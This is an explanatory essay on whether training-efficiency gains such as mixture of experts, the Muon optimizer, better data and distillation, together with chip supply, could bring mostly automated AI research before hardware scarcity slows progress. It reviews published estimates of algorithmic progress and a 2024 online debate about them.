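# Can more efficient training bring autonomous AI research before chip supply limits growth?

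## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

AI companies can make their next large model more capable by using more chips or by finding methods that get more out of the chips they have. Researchers call a gain from better methods a compute multiplier, meaning the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed for the same performance. Some forecasters argue that compute multipliers, together with the chips that manufacturers will deliver over the next few years, will produce AI systems able to do most AI research themselves before chip supply slows further growth. If they are right, a chip shortage will come too late to prevent this, because AI systems will already be finding the better methods. Otherwise, progress could slow for years when AI systems are close to being able to do most AI research but can't yet do it.

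### Training compute and effective compute

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next fragment of text. Post-training then shapes the model for tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. Developers count the arithmetic in both stages in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total for one model is its training compute. A very large training run might use 10²⁷ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32,000 years to do that much arithmetic, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need about four months.

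More training compute has made models more capable because it lets developers use more parameters, which can capture more patterns, and more text, which contains more patterns to capture. As developers increased both, prediction error fell along a smooth curve while compute grew by many factors of ten, and skills such as translation and programming improved too. This relationship has been observed but not proven. The smooth curve tracks only prediction error, so nobody can use it to tell when a model will become a competent researcher.

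An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains the effect of better training methods with a graph of capability against training compute. A better algorithm or better data moves the curve to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. The size of the shift is the compute multiplier, and effective compute is the multiplier times the physical training compute. For example, if a new method has a multiplier of three and a developer spends 10²⁷ FLOP on a training run, the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount the old method would have needed to produce an equally good model. Multipliers compound, so two independent threefold gains make a ninefold gain, which is almost an order of magnitude.

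Effective compute only has meaning relative to a stated baseline method, and the simple version assumes that a new method gives the same multiplier at every scale. If the multiplier grows with the size of the run, a method that gives a multiplier of three at 10²⁷ FLOP may give a far smaller one in a laboratory test at 10²⁰, and no single number describes the method. Effective compute is also an awkward measure of capability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* addresses this difficulty. Even after estimating how much faster research would go once AI does it, people still have to work out how much another tenfold gain in effective compute would improve AI systems that already match the best human experts.

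### Four premises

Let C be the physical compute of the largest training run in a given year, M the accumulated multiplier over some baseline method, and T the effective compute at which a model could carry out mostly autonomous AI research, meaning that AI systems choose, run and judge most of the research that improves AI while people play a minor role. The claim is that C × M reaches T while C is still growing fast, and that research does not stall afterwards. That takes four premises:

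1. Efficiency: multipliers keep lowering T/M, the physical compute that a research-capable system needs.
2. Supply: C keeps growing quickly for a few more years.
3. Timing: the two together cross the threshold before growth in C slows.
4. Continuation: once AI systems do most of the research, they can keep improving AI with limited chips.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first three interact. If the threshold is four orders of magnitude away, and physical compute and multipliers each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, the threshold is four years off. Suppose chip supply then cuts the growth of physical compute to a tenth of an order of magnitude a year after the second year. Progress continues at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year over the remaining two, and the threshold arrives after about five years and four months, a delay of sixteen months. If the threshold is eight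 orders of magnitude away, the same slowdown delays it by four years. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on T, the quantity that nobody has measured.

The efficiency premise has the most quantitative evidence. Researchers use released models to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score has fallen, or they retrain old and new designs and compare them. The Epoch AI newsletter essay gives a personal guess, not the organisation's estimate, that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from roughly twofold to fiftyfold. Even an exact figure would measure catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to repeat something a model has already done, whereas the premise concerns the compute needed to do something for the first time.

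The evidence for the supply premise includes chip orders, factory capacity, the output of high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that sits beside the processor), electricity, and the money that companies have committed. Factories and power lines take years to build, so supply is easier to forecast in the near term than any other part of the argument.

Evidence on timing is indirect because T has not been measured. It includes tests of AI systems on research tasks, records of how developers use their own models, and testimony from their employees. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, report that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They summarise the letter's first claim as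 saying that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted what appears to be the same letter in his newsletter, and its wording is softer: the leading companies "believe they could be close". Employees can see unreleased models and internal results, so their view deserves weight. But "close" doesn't specify an amount of compute, and believing that full automation could be close is a weaker claim than reporting that it is.

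People use past discoveries to judge the continuation premise, but they draw opposite conclusions from them. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* concludes that the largest algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which would put AI researchers with few chips at a disadvantage. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy replied that researchers first found the survey's three largest advances with around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below the frontier training runs of the time. Those advances were the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), mixture of experts (which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, or fragment of text) and multi-query attention (which saves memory when a model generates text). The two positions are closer than they look, because an idea can help mainly in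 large runs and still have a small effect in small ones. The question is then whether a careful researcher could predict the large benefit from the small effect.

### The exchange of 2024

Both sides of this argument appeared in July 2024 in the comments on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (Tabarrok, 2024). A month earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published *Situational Awareness*, an essay forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive job, by about 2027. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected another three to six orders of magnitude of effective compute within four years. Part of this would come from bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms, and the rest from "unhobbling", his word for letting models use tools and work as agents. Tabarrok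 accepted the technical forecast but disputed the politics. He thought AI would be more like electricity, an input that governments buy, than like the atomic bomb. The commenters debated the technical forecast.

One of them thought that only two to three orders of magnitude of compute scaling remained unless AI became dramatically more useful. After that, he expected a wait of many years for larger data centres, more efficient chips and better training methods. He also separated two thresholds that people often both call AGI. At the first, AI can carry out long tasks and so do many ordinary jobs. At the second, AI can do research and design better AI. In the scenario he called somewhat plausible, reaching the first threshold takes a training run of more than a year, $100 billion and 8 gigawatts of power. The resulting system only just works. It meanders, but it eventually catches its own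 systematic mistakes and gets routine jobs done. Its economic value sets off a new investment boom, but the second threshold requires another two to three orders of magnitude of compute, and the world has temporarily run out of chips and power.

He did not expect multipliers to close that gap. The ordinary "dense" Transformer, in which every parameter works on every token, had improved only about fivefold since its invention. Mixture of experts had added a significant gain, and the many alternatives to the standard attention mechanism had all performed similarly. Gaining more orders of magnitude would probably require a design quite unlike the Transformer. He thought one source of rapid hardware improvement was ending too, as chipmakers had already gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then to 4-bit and 6-bit ones. He also warned that an AI researcher whose training data stops before the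 latest findings may be unable to build on them. Merely keeping it useful could then require expensive retraining, which bears directly on continuation.

The commenter on the other side thought many easy gains remained. Developers kept releasing models that matched their predecessors but were faster and cheaper to use, such as GPT-4o after GPT-4, and he inferred that the newer models were smaller and had taken less compute to train. Researchers could also remove many parameters from a finished model without much harm, which suggested waste. He admitted that his inference about training compute would fail for a small model that had learned from a larger one's outputs or had trained on an unusually large amount of data. His opponent pressed the point about data. If developers make a model three times smaller than the most compute-efficient size and train it on nine times the data, training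 takes three times as much compute, and the model is about as good and cheaper to run. A model can therefore be cheaper to use than its predecessor even though it took more compute to train. This objection is sound, and it applies to anyone who treats falling prices as a measure of training efficiency.

The optimist also had an argument that did not depend on easy gains. In his reading of Aschenbrenner, rising investment supplied about 40% of the growth in effective compute, better hardware 20% and better algorithms 40%. If investment stopped growing, progress would continue at 60% of its former pace and the remaining wait would lengthen by two thirds. If only algorithms kept improving, the wait would be two and a half times as long. He rounded this to a factor of two, so if AGI were due in 2029 and investment stopped growing in 2028, AGI would arrive in 2030. This arithmetic works if the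 three contributions are independent, but they may not be. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the MIT FutureTech lab, traces 91% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates to the 2025 frontier to innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Where that holds, a halt in compute growth would also remove a good part of the 40% that comes from algorithms.

The two men eventually realized that they had been asking different questions. The optimist was asking how long a shortage of money would delay AGI of either sort, and he expected the two thresholds to fall close together. His opponent was asking whether the second threshold could come long after the first, since a long gap would give governments time to take control of the world's large computers. According to another reply in the thread, such a gap was unlikely, because a system with language models' existing abilities and the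 ability to keep working on long tasks would already be quite capable of AI research.

These figures are beliefs from mid-2024, and some have held up better than others. The sceptic assumed that models "robustly fail at long-horizon tasks", which is hard to reconcile with employees saying two years later that their companies may be close to automating research. His estimate of a fivefold gain has held up better than it may seem, because it covers the dense Transformer's architecture. In the Epoch AI newsletter essay, the writer suspects, again as a personal view, that most of the measured gain in efficiency comes from better data. The sceptic may therefore have been about right on architecture and badly wrong on the total. The same essay notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which would be unexpected if multipliers had been running out.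 The distinction between the two thresholds still holds, since a model that can finish a week of programming may not be able to decide which experiment is worth a week.

### Three senses of hardware scarcity

People use "hardware scarcity" for at least three conditions, and the premises fare differently under each.

In the mildest kind of chip shortage, a developer pays more per chip and waits longer for delivery, but its stock of chips still grows about as fast as before. All four premises can hold in such a market, and expensive chips give developers a stronger reason to look for multipliers. The shortage would probably reduce experiment compute, the share of chips that researchers use to test ideas, because paying customers compete for the same chips.

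The claim concerns a slowdown in which chip supply, rather than willingness to spend, limits how fast a developer's compute can grow. A company that used to triple its compute every year might now increase it by only half. At that point the fast growth described in the supply premise has ended, and the timing premise is true only if the threshold has already been reached. If it hasn't, efficiency multipliers have to cover most of the remaining distance, and they may weaken too if they depend on ever larger training runs. In the 2024 thread, the first limit was instead how much investors would risk on systems that did not yet earn much. Useful AI would remove that limit almost at once, but a chip shortage lasts until someone builds more factories.

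The harshest condition, and so the hardest test of the continuation premise, is a fixed stock of chips with none added. A government clampdown of the kind the 2024 sceptic imagined could cause this, as could a disaster at the factories, but forecasters mostly use it as a thought experiment to ask whether AI research could speed itself up through software alone (a "software intelligence explosion"). A developer with a fixed stock could still put more computation into a training run by letting it last twice as long, or into research by moving chips from serving customers. A company that gives a tenth of its chips to experiments could raise that share tenfold at most, and only once. After that, every further gain would have to come from better ideas, tested on the same chips. The claim is about slower growth in chip supply, where researchers still get some new chips each year, so proof that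 research would stall on a fixed stock would not settle it.

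## What makes training more efficient?

To measure a compute multiplier, developers train models with the old method and with the new one, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same prediction error, or loss. They repeat this at several sizes, because a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one. On a graph of loss against compute, each method then has its own falling curve, and the multiplier is the horizontal distance between the two curves at a chosen loss L:

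multiplier = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

In practice developers rarely hit exactly the same loss twice, so they fit a curve to the baseline runs and read the comparison off it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the procedure one team used. The baseline curve has the form L = aC^b + c, where c is the loss that would remain however much compute the team spent. The team trains a model with the proposed change using compute C, notes its loss L, and solves the baseline curve for the compute that the old recipe would have needed:

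multiplier = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

Every change to the pretraining recipe, including the data mixture and number format, had to pass this test. The team occasionally combined many accepted changes, used them to train a model one size larger, and adopted the combination as the new baseline only if the predicted gain appeared.

These curves are very flat, so a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large compute multiplier. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05. With that exponent, lowering loss by 1% is equivalent to using about 1.2 times as much compute, and lowering it by 3.4% is equivalent to using twice as much.

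A poorly tuned baseline can therefore produce a large multiplier even when the new method is no better. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took a recipe that many papers had used as their baseline and got a twofold speedup just by tuning its learning rate, which sets how large a step the model takes at each update. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examined a gain that another researcher had reported from a new schedule for one training setting. After equal tuning on both sides, only about 10% of the gain remained in the smallest models. That share grew with model size, reaching 21% in the largest models tested, which had only 15 million active parameters.

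The tests are also far smaller than the training runs they are meant to inform. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for recording research on model designs, compares designs at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. It searches four to six model sizes at each budget so that a new design doesn't have to use settings chosen for the old one. A 10²⁷ FLOP run is ten million times larger than the largest of these budgets.

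### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model can store much more knowledge than a dense Transformer for the same training compute. It replaces each of the Transformer's feed-forward blocks, which hold much of the stored knowledge, with many parallel blocks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, so the experts a token doesn't use add nothing to the total.

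The scaling law that forecasters usually cite comes from *Parameters vs FLOPs* by Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), who trained models with 0% to 98% of the experts idle, on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse model had more total parameters, fewer active ones, and more training text than the best dense model. The paper's text gives no multiplier, but one forecaster estimates from its graphs that the gain is about threefold when one parameter in eight is active and sixfold when about one in thirty is. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates from the same graphs that the best number of tokens per active parameter also rises about threefold at 8-fold sparsity and sixfold at 32-fold.

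A newer scaling law supports gains of this size. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and fitted the ratio C_dense/C_moe directly. The ratio rose as the share of active experts fell and as the compute budget grew. Their formula predicted a ratio above 7 at 10²² FLOP with about 3% of the experts active. To test this, they trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is better evidence than a fitted curve alone, because they made the prediction before the test, and the test used well over ten times the compute of the runs used to fit the formula.

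Their formulas also agree on how much text to train on. At 10²² FLOP, they imply that a model with about 8% of its experts active should train on 1.8 times as much text as a dense model with the same budget. It also does less arithmetic per token, so its ratio of training text to arithmetic per token is 3.2 times as high.

If the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is r, the optimal number of training tokens for a run with compute C is √(rC/6). *Slowdown After 2028* uses a ratio of 40 tokens per parameter for dense models, from Meta's report on Llama 3, and considers a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column of the table assumes a training set of 40 trillion tokens, about the size Meta disclosed for Llama 4 Scout.

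| Design | Compute multiplier | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Text wanted | Passes over 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 40 | 4.1 trillion | 160 trillion tokens | 4 |
| 8-fold sparse | about 3 | 120 | 2.4 trillion | 280 trillion tokens | 7 |
| About 30-fold sparse | about 6 | 240 | 1.7 trillion | 400 trillion tokens | 10 |

A sixfold multiplier means that the sparsest model performs like a dense one trained with six times the compute, or 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the same formula, that dense run would need 400 trillion tokens. Sparsity reduces the compute needed to match the larger run, but not the amount of text.

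Nobody has 400 trillion tokens of good text. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an estimate that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held only about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, even unfiltered. Developers can train on the same text several times. In experiments from 2023, about five passes were nearly as good as five times as much fresh text, with some benefit up to about fifteen passes, though those experiments used dense models.

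In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with mixture-of-experts models. They held the total number of training tokens fixed and shrank the pool of distinct text, so that models trained on it between one and 1,024 times. Small dense models could repeat their data eight times with little harm, while the performance of sparse models with the same number of active parameters began to decline at four. The sparse models still outperformed the dense ones up to 16 passes but did worse at 32. The harm from repetition depended on the total number of parameters, since inactive experts still add capacity to memorise. The router also settles early in training, so each expert keeps training on much the same small part of the text.

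For the example above, this suggests that a sparse model making ten passes would still beat a dense one, though by less than sixfold. The advantage could be much smaller, because larger and sparser models overfitted after fewer passes in these experiments, and none had more than 8.5 billion parameters. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, let sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 passes, but no remedy matched fresh text. The shortage of fresh text also gets worse with scale, as a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the same sparsity would call for 1,400 trillion tokens.

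Sparsity also puts extra demands on hardware, which Abnar and colleagues acknowledge they left out. The idle experts still occupy memory, and chips must pass tokens to one another to reach the right expert. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) measured the effect of these demands in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. When they fixed the number of operations, the best model under their formula was always the sparsest available, with 98.5% of parameters idle. When they instead fixed the hardware at four servers for five days, the best design was less sparse, because the chips spent so much time waiting on memory and communication that the sparsest designs could not finish the prescribed run. The second calculation is the relevant one for a developer short of chips, so multipliers counted in FLOP overstate how much extreme sparsity would help.

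Loss can also overstate how capable sparse models are. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse models did worse on reading comprehension than dense models with the same loss. They suspect that sparse models do too little computation per token, and they found signs that writing out their reasoning helps sparse models more than dense ones.

### Balancing parameters and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that for each tenfold increase in compute, developers make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and text should each grow about 3.2-fold instead. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher, an earlier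 DeepMind model that was four times larger and had used about the same compute.

This saving grows with the size of the training run, because a developer following the older advice moves further from the best balance with every increase in compute. In the breakdown that Epoch AI reproduces from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, correcting the balance is one of two changes behind most of the efficiency gained since the networks that preceded the Transformer. The correction requires no extra computation, but it does require more text, and a developer can make it only once. The best ratio changes with data and model design, which is why Meta later measured 40 tokens per parameter where DeepMind had found 20. Developers who train a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run give up part of the saving.

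### Optimizers

The optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of errors into changes to the parameters. The long-standing default, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change separately, using that parameter's recent history. Muon calculates the changes for a whole matrix of parameters together. A few directions usually dominate the raw update, so Muon makes the update's size more even across directions, and the model also learns along the weaker ones. It does this with a short series of matrix multiplications called a Newton–Schulz iteration.

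The often repeated figure of a twofold gain from Muon comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) reported that Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training FLOP, a multiplier of 1.9. They first had to add weight decay, which keeps parameters from becoming too large, because without it the gain shrank as the model and its training data grew.

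Wen and colleagues found a much smaller advantage. When they tuned every optimizer carefully, Muon's advantage over AdamW was 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. If that decline continued, little would remain at the frontier. The follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again measured an advantage of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but a variant that fixes the size of each parameter matrix gained 20–30%, and its lead grew with longer training. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) combined the same variant with a better rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones, and found it 1.58 times as efficient as ordinary Muon at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* reports that ordinary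 Muon was 1.55 times as efficient as AdamW, and its own variant 2.01 times.

Muon's efficiency multiplier probably can't be estimated more precisely than 1.1 to 2. Developers evidently think the gain persists in large runs, since Moonshot used a version of Muon for Kimi K2 and, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), DeepSeek used one for DeepSeek-V4. Adoption by companies that pay for their own chips is decent evidence that the multiplier is above one, but not that it is as high as two.

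Muon's drawback is its extra matrix arithmetic. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which tested small models, Muon performed better in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW trained the language models in less time because Muon's calculations took up more than half the training time. Large runs slow down much less. NVIDIA measured a 2% to 4% loss in model throughput on two mixture-of-experts models. The difference makes sense because Muon does its extra work once per update, however many tokens the update covers, and large runs process far more tokens per update.

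### Attention and numerical precision

Attention is the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the others in its context. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length, so designs that skip or compress some of them can save compute. According to the operation count in Abnar and colleagues' appendix, in a dense model with an internal width of 8,192, the comparisons take about 3% of each layer's arithmetic when the context is 2,048 tokens and two thirds when it is 131,072. Removing them entirely would give multipliers of 1.03 and 3, respectively, but real designs must keep some, so they gain less. Developers often do most of their pretraining on contexts of a few thousand tokens, so these designs help less with the bulk of pretraining than with long documents and AI agents working through long tasks. They can also reduce accuracy if they skip a comparison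 that matters.

FlashAttention, one of the best-known improvements to attention, computes the same result while moving less data in and out of the chip's memory. The chip spends less time waiting for data, so training finishes sooner. Because the FLOP count is unchanged, the speedup doesn't affect C_old/C_new.

Lower numerical precision is another gain that the formula doesn't include. Chips can store and multiply a model's numbers in 16 bits, 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, and chipmakers can fit more circuits for multiplying them into the same area. One of NVIDIA's Blackwell packages performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit format and about four times as many in 4-bit. The training run still takes the same number of operations, so a fourfold speedup counts as more compute and doesn't change the multiplier.

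The speedup from lower precision is partly a hardware gain. Software researchers have to find out which calculations tolerate less precise numbers, but the speedup exists only on chips with circuits for the shorter format, so a developer with older chips can't get it by changing its code. Forecasters who count lower precision as both faster hardware and better software count it twice. Lower precision also introduces rounding error, which can raise the loss or make training unstable, so developers keep sensitive steps in longer formats. *Puro-2B* (2026), for example, accumulated gradients and the optimizer's running records in 32 bits but kept the saved weights in 16.

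### Better data

Models learn very little from much of the web. Filtering removes duplicates, spam and badly extracted pages, so that compute goes to text worth predicting. The standard filter for DCLM, a large public collection, keeps 2.4% of a raw pool of 280 trillion tokens. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, models trained on more of the filtered text did better, provided they saw it once.

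But a filter that strict leaves about a fortieth of the text. Jha and colleagues trained a model on 32 passes over the strictly filtered data, and it did worse than one trained on a single pass over unfiltered text. They concluded that a milder filter with some repetition would probably beat either extreme. Filtering and sparsity therefore compete for the same scarce text, so a developer cannot calculate their combined gain by multiplying the best result for each.

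Synthetic data is text that a model writes or rewrites for training. A developer can turn a terse proof into a worked explanation, restate one fact in several ways, or produce practice problems in subjects that the web covers poorly. Epoch AI cites the Phi family of small models as an extreme example. Generating the data uses compute, and the generating model may pass on its errors. Developers also pay for human work. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

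It is hard to put a single number on how much better data improves training efficiency, partly because loss depends on the text used to measure it. A model trained on textbooks will predict textbooks well and forum posts badly. Researchers can use benchmark scores instead, but training on text that resembles the benchmark inflates them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives one indication of scale, reporting that the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's share because other improvements contributed too, and for the same reason the whole gain can't be credited to better data.

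### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the original form, the student is trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, which contains more information than the single token that came next. Today companies often just train the student on text the teacher has written, including its reasoning. Both methods give the student a much clearer training signal than raw web pages would.

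DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a multiplier of about 33, but only for a developer who doesn't have to train the teacher. A developer who started with neither model would use 103% of BERT's compute to get a slightly less capable model, so the multiplier would be just below one. If ten such students learned from the same teacher, each one's share of the total would be 13% of BERT's compute, and the multiplier would be nearly 8.

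Chinese companies and other developers with few chips are often in that position, since they can buy access to a leading model's outputs for far less than it cost to train. Outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, have been used to train smaller Qwen models, and about 4 billion tokens are enough for this. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA, but it reached 83.9% on MATH, an easier mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%. Distillation saved several orders of magnitude of pretraining compute as measured on MATH, but only a few-fold as measured on GPQA. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities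 is several-fold, but less than tenfold.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. It doesn't by itself produce more capable frontier models, because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. A frontier company can still benefit by distilling its own large model into a small one, which frees chips that were serving customers and lets it run more copies in research. Training on generated data can also take a model beyond its teacher if something other than the teacher checks the data. For example, a model that solves a hard problem once in fifty attempts can produce good training data if a program picks out the correct attempt. The new information then comes from the checker, and the method is close to reinforcement learning.

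### Reinforcement learning and reasoning training

When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, they choose problems with answers that a program can check. Most of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts, so developers save compute by getting the model to learn more from each attempt. Older methods trained a second model, called a critic, to predict how well each attempt would go. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, removes the critic. Instead, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training rule compares each score with the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing, so a later refinement called DAPO drops those problems.

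Nobody has published a multiplier for these methods that is as good as those for pretraining. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the smooth loss curve, and companies rarely disclose how much compute they spend on it. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, about a tenth of its estimate for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch calls the o1 estimate speculative, and DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that the approach worked.

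Some reasoning training may need very little data. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that training an ordinary chat model on just 1,000 worked examples of reasoning produced s1, which came close to models trained with reinforcement learning. The distillation caveat applies here too, because a stronger reasoning model wrote the examples.

The essay suggests, based on this result, that reasoning training may mostly draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave models many tries at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models on one try, but the original models caught up at between 8 and 400 tries, depending on the benchmark, and then overtook them. If this held generally, efficient reinforcement learning would make a model more reliable only on problems it could already solve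 after pretraining. But the experiment is weak evidence about much longer training, because it covered only 150 to 450 training steps at a time when developers spent little on reinforcement learning. According to Wen and colleagues, pretraining was over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3.

Reasoning training also shifts some of the compute from training to use. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering each question. For a company that wants to run AI researchers around the clock on a limited number of chips, a method that halves training compute but doubles the length of every answer could easily use more compute than it saves.

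## How fast has the compute needed for a given capability fallen?

Researchers estimate the yearly rate of progress by measuring how much less training compute a later model needed to reach the same score as an earlier one. They can't get this rate by multiplying together the gains from separate techniques, because many of the gains overlap and companies keep some of them secret. Estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, which means better software cuts the compute needed tenfold in a little over two years at the low end and in less than seven months at the high end.

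### Two methods

The simpler method takes the models that reached a chosen capability level and keeps each one that used less training compute than any earlier model in that group. A straight line fitted to these models over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the annual rate of decline. This requires no theory of how compute turns into capability. But few models set records at any one level, so a single unusual model can change the estimated rate a lot.

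The first model on the line is especially likely to distort the estimate. Suppose an efficient developer could have reached some score with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2024, 10²⁴ a year later, and a third of that in January 2026. A line through those points falls threefold a year. If the company that got there first was rich and in a hurry, and spent 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line through its model and the same two later ones falls about 9.5-fold a year. An analyst who had only the first two points would get thirtyfold. A wasteful model that comes out later doesn't affect the line, which includes only models that set a new record for least compute.

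Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-5, released about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold improvement in a month is an improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

The other method fits an equation to many models at once. In its simplest form,

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

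Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b covers everything else, including algorithms, data and the developer's skill. If b rises by Δb in a year, reaching the same capability takes e^(Δb/k) times less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares measuring b to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for inputs. Misjudging compute's contribution therefore also means misjudging software's. This is easy to do because developers were adding compute and improving their methods in the same years.

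### The main estimates

Later work usually starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted text in two standard collections. It estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The first version gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months (1.8- to 5.3-fold a year). The conference version kept the central estimate but gave a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months (1.5- to 64-fold a year). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, which is close to the narrower interval and suggests more precision than the conference version supports.

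Researchers can use text prediction to compare models over a decade. Benchmarks stop being useful much sooner, because once the best models score near 100%, the test can't distinguish between newer ones. The Rosetta Stone paper gets around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

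To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Three generations of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. This estimate varies widely with the data and method used. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives about fourfold and from Llama 3.1 alone about twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. Estimating k from all the models together gave 2.7-fold at the frontier, while a regression on both compute and release date gave twentyfold. The line method gave results from twofold to 400-fold depending on the capability level, with a median of about tenfold.

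A more relevant figure for a chip shortage is how fast frontier capability would have risen if training compute had stayed constant. The same paper's central estimate implies about 0.3 units a year, compared with the actual 0.55. Software would then account for slightly more than half of recent progress, if its gains don't depend on compute growing.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he applied the line method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's training compute figures and an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and his weighted average fell 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. Individual lines fell by anywhere from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Allowing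 for other evidence, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and used about a tenth as much training compute. But the newer model wrote far longer answers and cost more to run, so Alibaba had moved some of the expense from training to use.

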